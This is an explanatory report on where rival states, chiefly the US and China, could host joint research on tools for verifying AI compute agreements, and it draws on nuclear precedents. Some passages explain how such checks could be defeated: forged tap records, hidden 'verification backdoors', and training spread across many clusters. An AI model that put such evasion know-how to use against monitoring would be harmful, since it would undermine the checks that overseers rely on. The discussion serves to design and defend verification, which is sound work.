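# Choosing an Institutional Home for Joint AI Verification Research between Rival States

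## What joint AI verification research is and why its location matters

Verification means checking whether another party to an agreement is keeping it. In joint verification research, rival states work together to design, build or test the tools for these checks, before or apart from using them to enforce anything. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rivals that matter most are the United States and China. They have no agreement limiting AI development, and most of the tools needed to verify one are unfinished. If they built those tools together, they would need an institution to host the work, called the venue or institutional home.

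*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as whatever raises one party's confidence that the other follows the rules, usually by catching violations. Confidence comes in degrees, so a tool can be useful without being conclusive. Researchers call the party showing that it complies the prover and the party checking the verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state is both. Each therefore wants tools that can detect the other's violations but reveal little enough that it would accept them in its own data centres.

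### One claim, worked through

Suppose a state declares that a certain cluster only runs finished AI models and trains none. A cluster is a large group of AI accelerators, chips specialised for training or running AI models, wired together to work as one machine. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The distinction matters because an agreement might restrict making new models while leaving everyone free to use existing ones. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, lists "inference and not training" first among its sample claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

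To believe the claim, the verifier has to know how many chips the cluster holds and what they did over the period in question. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping for this called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, the verifier tests the register, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Unverified hours add up across clusters. For example, if a cluster of ten thousand chips runs for thirty days, it supplies 7.2 million chip-hours. If the checks cover 99 percent of them, 72,000 remain, which may be harmless. A hundred such clusters with the same gap leave 7.2 million, as much as one cluster supplies in a month. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training over many sites in roughly this way, and they conclude that inspectors may have to watch even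 fairly small data centres.

Amodo lists other information that has to stay hidden: model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated details of the infrastructure. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copied them could run the model. The simplest check would be to let foreign inspectors read the machines' code and memory, but that would reveal most of this information. So designers aim for an information barrier, which is equipment and procedures that measure something secret but release only an agreed answer, often a yes or no.

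Engineers are working on several kinds of tool:

- A network tap records or summarises the data passing between machines in a data centre.
- Recomputation reruns a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match.
- Power monitoring uses the electricity that chips draw to infer what sort of work they are doing.
- Proof of memory erasure shows that a machine has wiped its memory, so that no undeclared model or data sits there.
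- A tamper-evident enclosure reveals any attempt to open or alter the device inside, and in some designs destroys the chip.
- A mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and software all parties have checked, runs computations that none of them could trust elsewhere.

None of these is enough alone. If one declared job in a hundred is false, recomputing 300 jobs chosen at random catches at least one false job about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). That holds only if the operator cannot invent a plausible record afterwards, which a network tap helps prevent by storing a fingerprint of the data as it crosses the wire. Recomputation also cannot detect jobs that the operator left out of the register, so the verifier needs an independent measure of how busy the chips were. Power readings could provide one, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify work by power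 use when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it.

They are more hopeful about limiting bandwidth. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text answers, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines, but not access to the code.

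Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the great majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development. But they thought engineers could design and test one design, a secure processor fitted to existing chips inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, in under two years. Pilots on real servers, including Amodo's, have since begun. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can already count chips and set up cameras. An agreement reached in a hurry would therefore rely on foreign inspectors walking through data centres, the kind of access governments are likely to resist most. Better tools would reduce the need for such access, but only if work on them had started early.

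### Researching, operating and judging

People often use "an international body for AI verification" to cover three different jobs: research, operation and judgement. In the cluster example, research is when engineers build a network tap and a red team, a group assigned to defeat it, tries to sneak a training run past it. Operation is when inspectors install the finished tap in a working data centre and collect its readings every month. If the readings look wrong one month, somebody has to judge whether the state has broken the agreement and what should follow, which is mostly a political decision.

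Research, operation and judgement make very different demands on a host. Research requires no treaty. It can use models of no commercial or military value on machines that hold no secrets, and a failed test is a useful result. Operation brings inspectors close to real secrets and needs a legal right of entry. Judgement needs authority that both governments accept, which a laboratory does not have and probably should not seek. An institution that is unfit to judge violations could still be a good home for research, so critics who reject a proposed research venue because it could never police a treaty are applying the requirements of a different job. Joint verification research covers only the first job. The nuclear field has a precedent for keeping it separate in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out measuring methods at each other's test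 sites.

### Why the place matters

A tool that one side builds alone gives the other side reason to distrust it. The prover may fear that a tool built by the verifier has a back door that sends out more than the agreed answer, while the verifier may fear that a tool built by the prover has a blind spot that could hide a training run. Publishing the design helps only partly, because careful reviewers can miss a flaw in a chip or its built-in software, and the installed device may not match the published design.

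Some Nvidia accelerators offer a trusted execution environment, a protected zone on the chip that can be limited to running code both parties have approved and that hides the data inside from both. Scher and Thiergart see this as a promising way to test a rival's model without stealing it, but doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a determined state. Beijing faces the further difficulty that an American company makes the protected zone, and Washington would face the same difficulty with a Huawei chip.

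Building together addresses much of this. Each side's engineers can choose components at random, watch the assembly and attack the result. But it also exposes people, secrets and hardware to a rival, and the venue strongly affects how serious that exposure is.

The people involved have to travel, and may come home under suspicion. Conditions for such contacts were poor in late 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, resigned that November over what Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described as a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. After such news, an engineer might have hesitated to spend six months in a shared laboratory with the other side's specialists.

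Serious red-teaming involves secrets because the team needs realistic workloads and a good knowledge of where data centres are weak. Every method it finds for beating the tool would also help a state evade a future agreement, and some would be useful for espionage.

Export law can restrict the hardware a project uses. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Moving a project to a third country would not by itself exempt it from American rules.

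The host state is the country where the venue operates and whose law applies there. It also decides who gets a visa and whether the police may seize a server, and its intelligence service may be able to enter the building at night. If one side has had a jointly built device to itself for a weekend, the other has reason to distrust the device again, and much of the benefit of building it together is lost.

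### Where the politics stands

The US and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, an account of those negotiations by an official at China's Ministry of Commerce. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. This arrangement gives it senior attention, but probably also makes it depend on a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

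The negotiators agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next session before the end of November. Both commitments appeared in the results of the Washington summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that week. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

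Whether the November session of the dialogue took place is unconfirmed, and no result is on record. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*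 (2026), still described the session as set for that month.

The United States and China also have no public agreement to do joint verification research. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the dialogue and the incident channel have no verification mechanisms. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other without limiting what either may build. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, published a likely November agenda that listed a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents and wider international participation, but not verification research.

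Two items come close to joint verification research. Exchanging testing practices would bring technical staff into contact, though it would involve much less collaboration than building a device together. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the reporting rules to specify what happens when a state fails to report, which raises the question of how the other state would find out.

Some of the demand for tools has come from inside the industry. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodo interprets this as a call for verification, reasoning that neither country would slow down just because the other promised to. That interpretation serves Amodo's interests,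 but the reasoning seems sound.

The White House has so far leaned the other way. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent has called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and Thiergart concede that if export controls and tight security around model weights preserved that lead, Washington could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law and would not need China's cooperation, at least for a while. But research binds neither side to an agreement, and a government that later wanted one could not quickly make up the years of research it had missed.

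The choice of a home is therefore still open. Five kinds of venue could host the work:

- National laboratories are state research establishments, some of which have decades of experience with nuclear secrets and nuclear monitoring.
- Government AI institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and several of them already work together in an international network.
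- Research centres in third countries would put the work on territory that neither rival governs.
- Universities and independent organisations could host it outside government, as could Track II dialogues, the regular talks between experts from rival states who do not officially represent their governments.
- Technical bodies tied to a treaty or negotiation would follow the model of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which has built and run the monitoring system of the nuclear test ban treaty since 1996, although the treaty is not in force.

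## Deciding which work needs a shared home and what the home must provide

Rival states can build verification tools together, or each can run a national programme and exchange the results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes collaboration, in which parties pursue a shared goal jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue an agreed goal independently. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together, while the 27 nations that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI in 2024 were only coordinating. Coordination needs little more than a place to meet, so the choice of institutional home matters mainly for work that the two sides must do together.

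### Parallel programmes or joint work

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share warnings and testing methods through official talks or Track II dialogues. This exposes little, because neither country hands over a device or opens a laboratory. It also starts sooner, since national programmes can use the budgets, staff and security rules they already have, while a joint project has to wait for visas, export licences and an agreed charter.

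The United States set a good precedent in the early 1960s when it shared the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. But only the state using a lock has to believe that it works, whereas a verification tool has to convince the other side.

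Sheehan writes about AI safety in general, where a more modest aim makes sense. In a long conversation, American officials can often tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk, but they cannot simply take their counterparts' word that anyone is testing for it. Verification is meant to check such claims, so exchanging reports on separately built tools would leave much of the problem unsolved.

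If each side builds its own network tap, Washington would want the American one installed on a Chinese cluster and Beijing would want the Chinese one. They could install both, and Beijing could physically limit what the American device sends out. That would ease the fear of leaks, but the device could still be used to sabotage the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that all parties use the same simple, open-source design, which both have vetted and have "perhaps jointly developed". Because joint development is only a possibility here, both sides have to examine the final device but may not need to share a laboratory from the start of the design work.

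Compatibility is another reason for joint work. A tool designed around Nvidia's hardware may not work on a Huawei cluster, and engineers who meet only to swap finished designs will discover this late.

Some of the demand for joint design comes from China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an opinion article from Tsinghua University, argues that American institutions set most of the standards for judging whether American models are safe, so Beijing cannot separate those standards from the interests of American companies. Washington, meanwhile, gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, and wants scientists from both countries, along with others from Europe and Singapore, to build verification systems while trust is still scarce. The article is one scholar's opinion and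 does not commit any ministry to act, but it suggests that even a good finished tool from America would be poorly received.

Joint work can be very slow. ITER, a fusion project shared by several rival powers, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote about it. So the sides should probably work separately, except where each would believe a result only if it had been present.

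### Five packages of work

A July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, lists the remaining work in the most detail. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, it describes six layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent evidence: security features inside AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors that measure properties such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Most of the listed tasks concern the chip features, taps and sensors, which need research.

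As of early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, most of the listed problems were receiving little or no work. Ordinary computer security usually lets the user trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, but between rival states, a government could direct all of them to collude. Funding was also short. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a family of designs that combine network taps with tamper-resistant enclosures. They expected to give another $2–10 million in 2025 for a wider class of hardware mechanisms, some unrelated to verification. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100, $4.1 million would buy about 137 accelerators, not including servers. These figures are now well over a year old.

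Baker and colleagues also propose starting with early development and pilots, then having world-class red teams attack the design, and only then manufacturing it. The best red teams and the chip manufacturers have little time, so it makes sense to approach them only with a design that has survived simpler tests.

For choosing a venue, it helps to regroup the tasks by what they demand of a host.

| Work package | Typical tasks | Most sensitive part | Must both sides be present? |
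|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing claims and protocols | Deciding which clusters count; fixing what a tool may report | Negotiating positions | Yes, but a meeting room is enough |
| Building devices | Taps, sensors, tamper-evident enclosures | Proprietary chip connections; chances to plant a back door | For choosing parts, assembly and inspection, but not for early prototypes |
| Testing on accelerators | Measuring power draw; recomputing sample jobs | Chip performance data; knowledge that speeds up training | Not if each side can repeat the tests on the same chips |
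| Red-teaming | Forging records; opening enclosures unnoticed | Methods that beat the tool | For agreeing on fixes, but not for the attacks |
| Trials in working data centres | Running the tools beside real workloads | Model weights, customer data, site security | Yes |

Agreeing on claims and protocols determines how intrusive the rest of verification will be. Baker and colleagues aim to check only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips running for months. If the threshold were a few dozen chips, inspectors would have to account for gaming hardware, because 100 high-end gaming cards have roughly the computing power of 33 H100s. Both states need to take part in this work because the choice of words is political. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that when the two governments announced their AI dialogue in September 2026, the White House called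 it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Terms such as "training" and "large-scale" will need much more care.

Specialists have already shown that they can start on this package without a shared laboratory. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks for lessons in past cooperation, examines how to turn broad aims for governing AI into concrete claims that can be checked, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. It also treats mutually trusted research and development as a separate subject from the merits of any one mechanism. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding practical arrangements that both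 sides accept will take more research and testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. A venue open only to scholars could therefore do useful work on claims but would struggle with the later packages.

The main choice in building verification devices is how close to the chip to place them. Security features inside the accelerator would reveal the most about its work. But if those in current chips prove too weak, owners may have to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost about $120 billion for four million H100s. Separate devices avoid that expense, but a tap that reads all the traffic between accelerators would require Nvidia or Huawei to redesign proprietary hardware, which neither is likely to do in front of the other's engineers. A tap further out captures less but can use more ordinary parts, and a simple power sensor reveals hardly any secrets.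 A joint project would do well to begin with these two devices. The sides need to be in the same room when they choose components, watch the assembly, scan the finished devices and take apart a random few.

Testing on accelerators is delicate because a company that knows exactly how fast its chips could run can train its models faster. One task on the RAND list is to work out how efficiently a given cluster could run a given job and how much power it should draw. If the job takes longer than it should, the operator may be using the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues presume that AI companies already do some of this modelling to speed up their training.

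If the two sides run the same open tests at home and swap readings, readings from a machine the other side cannot examine are just another declaration. Simulating the rival's chip in software is hardly practical, since one of the RAND interviewees put the overhead at around 10,000 times. Each side therefore needs the same models of chip at home, or has to send people to watch the tests.

Red-teamers from rival states may have an incentive to hide the flaws they find. If Chinese engineers find a way to forge a tap's records, reporting it would improve the tool, but keeping quiet would let China cheat later. American engineers face the same temptation, and sharing a laboratory does not remove it. Independent hackers working for a bounty have less reason to keep quiet. But companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for critical hardware flaws, according to Baker and colleagues, and a state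 could easily pay more.

Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or attacks by intelligence agencies. No agency will show its methods to a rival, so each side would need its own copies of the device and its own closed laboratory. The shared home would receive reports of flaws and agree on the fixes. Baker and colleagues also suggest publishing some details of the mechanisms and keeping others secret to make cheating harder. Keeping details secret is difficult in a joint project because the people a state would want to hide them from helped design the tool.

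Trials in working data centres cannot take place at the venue, because they need somebody's real machines. The host contributes the devices, the trained staff and the rules for visits. In nuclear arms control, officials of the inspected state accompany inspectors throughout, and something similar would probably apply here. A company could voluntarily run the first trials alone and admit foreign visitors once the tools no longer crashed its servers.

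### How risky the work is

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks that a government might see in cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could advance AI capabilities generally, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology.
- It could create openings for sabotage, for example through a back door in shared software.

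They then compare four areas of research and judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

The rating rests mainly on the distinction between confirming a claim and discovering something new. Asking what data went into a model reveals new information, whereas asking whether the developer used a particular dataset only confirms or refutes an existing claim. Similarly, a method for proving how much computing a training run used probably teaches nobody to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

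Infrastructure is harder to confine. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and connecting it to national systems may reveal how those systems work. Evaluations can help developers because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, is a valuable testing technique that also greatly improved results on many tasks. Tests of a model's skill at cyber-attacks can also reveal what a state knows about its own weak points, and the rival can use them to measure its progress in building a model with that skill.

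Bucknall and colleagues give several exceptions to their reassurance about verification. Model checking, a mathematical method for proving how a system behaves, can uncover properties that the system's developers did not know about. Designing verification into hardware may require deep knowledge of existing chips. Inspectors counting accelerators may notice how the building is guarded. A partner could also hide a "verification backdoor" in the joint tool, which would let that partner cheat while appearing compliant. They suggest developing everything in the open and paying large bounties for finding flaws, which would help against backdoors but would not keep inspectors from seeing a building's security.

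The low risk rating does not fit every package of work equally well. A test bed with real accelerators is shared infrastructure, whatever its purpose, and Bucknall and colleagues even suggest that an international research cluster could also be used to demonstrate verifiable computing. The rating therefore fits agreeing claims and protocols, and most work on simple external devices, but it is much less reassuring about accelerator tests, red-teaming or trials in data centres. It also does not cover everything that people call verification. Dong wants scientists from both countries to decide together which capabilities to test, and names writing attack code as one that needs evaluation. That work falls within the area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as riskier.

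These ratings are reasoned judgements, not based on a record of past leaks or sabotage, and they do not consider benefits. The November 2026 paper is not an entirely independent second opinion, since Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both. A security agency would want to assess each package itself.

### Questions to ask of a venue

The packages and risks lead to five criteria. Whoever chooses a venue should be able to answer most of the questions from its charter, budget and equipment list, and should be suspicious if the venue's staff can only give the answers in conversation.

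- Credibility: Who appoints the director and the technical staff? Who pays, and would the work survive if one side stopped paying? Who can veto a test or hold back a result? Can each side reproduce the results at home?
- Security controls: Who can enter the laboratory at night? Can either side bring in equipment that the other has not inspected? Where do the devices stay between sessions, and who would notice if somebody opened one?
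- Hardware access: Which American and Chinese accelerators can both teams legally use, how many, and from what date? Can the engineers attach devices to the machines and take them apart, or only rent time on them remotely?
- Speed: When could the first test run, counting the time for visas, licences and building work?
- Durability: What happens to the staff, the devices and the unpublished results if the two governments stop talking?

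Reproducibility should carry the most weight in judging credibility. If Chinese engineers can rerun every test on their own machines, it matters less that an American chaired the meeting or a European foundation paid for the servers. The need to reproduce results also favours cheap experiments, because few institutions can afford to repeat a very expensive one.

Vetoes need to be narrow. Each government will insist on a right to keep its own secrets out of the laboratory, and neither is likely to join without one, but neither should have a right to suppress unwelcome results. A report that somebody defeated a tap in an afternoon is among the most valuable findings the project can produce, and the side that wanted the tap adopted may be tempted to suppress it. The charter could let each side withhold its own material before a test but not the outcome afterwards, except for details that would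 help an attacker.

Credibility and speed often conflict. Baker and colleagues observe that states may more easily trust a third party to do the checking in good faith, but that it may take longer to set up. The same probably applies to a research host. An existing laboratory in one of the rival countries might have machines running within months but never persuade the other side to trust it. A new neutral centre could spend two years recruiting staff and fitting out a building before testing anything.

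How long a joint laboratory lasts depends partly on what the governments expect to get from it. Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety work in exchange for looser American chip controls, because a half-hearted concession will not produce serious research. Under such a deal, Beijing could also withdraw its engineers if Washington tightened the controls again, and the laboratory would lose people who had spent years learning how the devices fail. Committing money for several years and keeping copies of all designs and test data in both countries would help the laboratory last.

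### Why an average misleads

Choosing the venue with the highest average score across all criteria can be a mistake. The example below uses invented scores from 1 (the venue offers essentially nothing) to 5 (it offers everything the work requires). It covers only three criteria to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Imaginary venue | Credibility | Security controls | Hardware access | Average | At least 3 on each? |
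|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | No |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | Yes |

Venue A has the higher average score. It is impartial and well guarded, but it has no accelerators, so nobody can test hardware there. Venue B is mediocre on every criterion but can host the work.

Giving hardware more weight does not solve the problem. If hardware access has a weight of *w* and the other two criteria share the rest, A scores 5 − 4*w* and B still scores 3, so A falls behind only when *w* is greater than one half. A venue with excellent machines and no credibility is just as useless, and ruling it out in the same way would require credibility to have more than half the weight too, which is impossible because the weights add up to one. Setting a minimum score on each criterion removes both A and the venue without credibility, and the average can then rank those that remain.

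The minimums should depend on the package. Agreeing on claims and protocols needs no accelerators, so that work has no hardware minimum and A is clearly the better choice for it. For tests on accelerators, the venue needs enough machines to run a realistic job. For trials in data centres, the venue needs the trust of the companies whose sites the teams will visit, and its own machines hardly matter. The minimums are best set before anyone looks at candidates, because people who already have a favourite will be tempted to set them just low enough for it to pass.

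When a venue gets a failing score, assessors should also ask whether anyone can raise it. A venue that fails only on hardware is worth reconsidering because money can buy servers, though export law may limit which ones and who may use them. One that fails on credibility probably is not, because more funding would not easily change the host state's police powers or persuade Beijing that a US government laboratory is neutral.

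If no candidate meets every minimum, the packages can go to different homes. Engineers might agree on the claims in one country, build the tap in another, and attack copies of it in their own closed laboratories, but both sides would have reason to inspect a device again every time it changed hands.

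## National laboratories as hosts

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, while most of the others do civilian science. China's nearest equivalent to these three is the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP). Weapons laboratories have much of what joint verification research needs, including guarded buildings, staff with security clearances, and long experience measuring what a rival is doing. They have worked with their counterparts in rival states, with very mixed results.

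### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it for 16 years. They disagreed about how to measure an explosion on the other's territory.

The Soviet Union preferred seismology, in which distant instruments record the tremor from an explosion and analysts convert its strength into the explosion's yield. The conversion depends on the local rock, and the Americans had never measured an explosion of known size at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Some specialists thought distant readings could be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 once somebody had calibrated the site. A reading of 150 kilotons would then mean a true yield between roughly 115 and 195 kilotons.

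The Reagan administration considered this too uncertain and wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and the returning pulses show how quickly it shortens, which depends on the size of the explosion. CORRTEX works well, but the verifier has to bring equipment within metres of a rival's bomb before it goes off.

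In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides decided to settle the argument by experiment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The governments agreed to the plan at the Washington summit that December, according to a White House statement of 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library). Soviet specialists were in Nevada by January 1988, and planning for an equipment airlift was under way by April, before the foreign ministers signed the formal agreement in May.

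The Americans set off the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August, a little over eight months after the summit. The Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk followed on 14 September. At each site, both teams used their own cables and recorders to measure the shock wave, and both countries measured the tremor from a distance. The Soviet team in Nevada worked from its own trailer. At Semipalatinsk, the Americans ran their cable down a second hole, roughly ten metres from the shaft that held the bomb, so they did not have to touch the bomb. Because both sides measured the same two explosions, they could compare the methods directly and check each other's readings.

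On the day of the second explosion, Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use, according to a second statement from the Reagan Library (1988). He is unlikely to have seen a full analysis by then. The Soviet negotiators eventually accepted the method, but the Americans had to accept seismology too. Under the protocol signed in June 1990, the verifier could use CORRTEX-style measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and could also take readings at seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site. The treaty came into force that December. Both countries had stopped testing by the end of 1992, so inspectors had little chance to use their new rights.

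The experiment shows that rival weapons laboratories can organise a joint test quickly, but it had advantages that AI verification lacks. The two governments had already agreed on a limit and disagreed about only one number, and earlier work had shown what the instruments could do. American and Soviet academics had also begun unofficial seismic monitoring near Semipalatinsk in 1986. No AI treaty is waiting for ratification, and network taps are much less mature than seismometers were.

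### Two exchanges that ended differently

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, later said that the main result of the experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. By 1993 he was Russia's minister of atomic energy, and his laboratories were working with the American ones.

American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet Union had left Russian weapons scientists short of money and American officials worried about poorly secured nuclear material. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories that year. The two sides started with basic science and went on to protecting nuclear material, and the United States paid for much of the work. The cooperation lasted about two decades, until the crisis over Ukraine in 2014 ended most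 of it.

Hecker also tried to build an exchange with China, as he describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Chinese physicists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and CAEP's leaders wanted to collaborate on a broad range of science. The State Department approved a much narrower programme in July 1994, starting with arms control and nonproliferation. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by a project manager at Sandia, describes how it worked. Officials stayed out of the meetings, but a group from six US government bodies supervised the programme. Each side paid its own costs, and no American money went to China.

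Some of this was joint verification research in the strict sense. American and Chinese scientists compared methods for tracing airborne material to its source, which would help verify the nuclear test ban. The largest project, in mid-1998, demonstrated ways to guard and account for nuclear material at a civilian institute near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the building, nuclear material and measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and software.

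Another proposal failed in 1996, when the Americans suggested jointly analysing tremors from mining in both countries so that monitors would not mistake a mine blast for a bomb. CAEP replied that this was outside its scope. China's former test organisation, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, feared that the data might help the Americans work out the yields of past Chinese tests. AI researchers could easily run into the same difficulty when they ask for baseline power readings from a cluster.

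The exchange ended in 1999. A US House committee under Christopher Cox had first investigated American companies that launched satellites on Chinese rockets, then turned to the weapons laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. That March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. American agencies discouraged further contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

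The exchange itself was probably not the source of the leak. The warhead information came to light in 1995, when a Chinese source walked into a CIA office in Taiwan, but the joint projects began only in 1997. This timing does not rule out the earlier visits, which went back almost two decades. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says that elaborate controls governed the exchange from the beginning. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the period and so is hardly a neutral witness, points out that nobody has proved the allegations of espionage there. But a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah came to a fairly similar view in 1999. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs, but also recognised the potential value of contacts between the laboratories.

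The Americans were collecting information too. Five of them visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1990, and Hecker says that three had ties to American intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese nuclear tests more precisely. Security officers are therefore sometimes correct when they assume that visiting scientists will report to an intelligence agency.

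### Why the Chinese exchange collapsed

Hecker first points to the difference in experience. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met as peers. China had conducted only about 45, so American critics could argue that it had more to learn from the exchange, which made the exchange hard to defend once the espionage story broke. The Russian exchange also addressed an obvious danger that frightened people in both capitals, and it received substantial American funding.

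He also blames the close supervision, under which the scientists could not follow up the research topics they had discussed with CAEP and lost the personal ties they had built. A laboratory director might be expected to dislike supervision, and looser rules would probably have given Cox more to criticise. Still, the controls did not save the programme. They could satisfy the officials who ran them, but Congress and the public knew little about them.

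The most useful evidence comes from the attempt to resume the exchange. In late 2003 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons chief, Linton Brooks, wrote that the United States was willing to restart it. General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Qian would not give way, because the Cox Report had humiliated the Chinese scientists, whose friends and families now suspected them of copying American designs. CAEP never resumed the exchange.

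The governments in a joint AI project could prepare for such a dispute by signing a short public statement every year of what each had gained. This would take very little effort while relations were good, and it would make it harder for critics to claim later that only one side had benefited.

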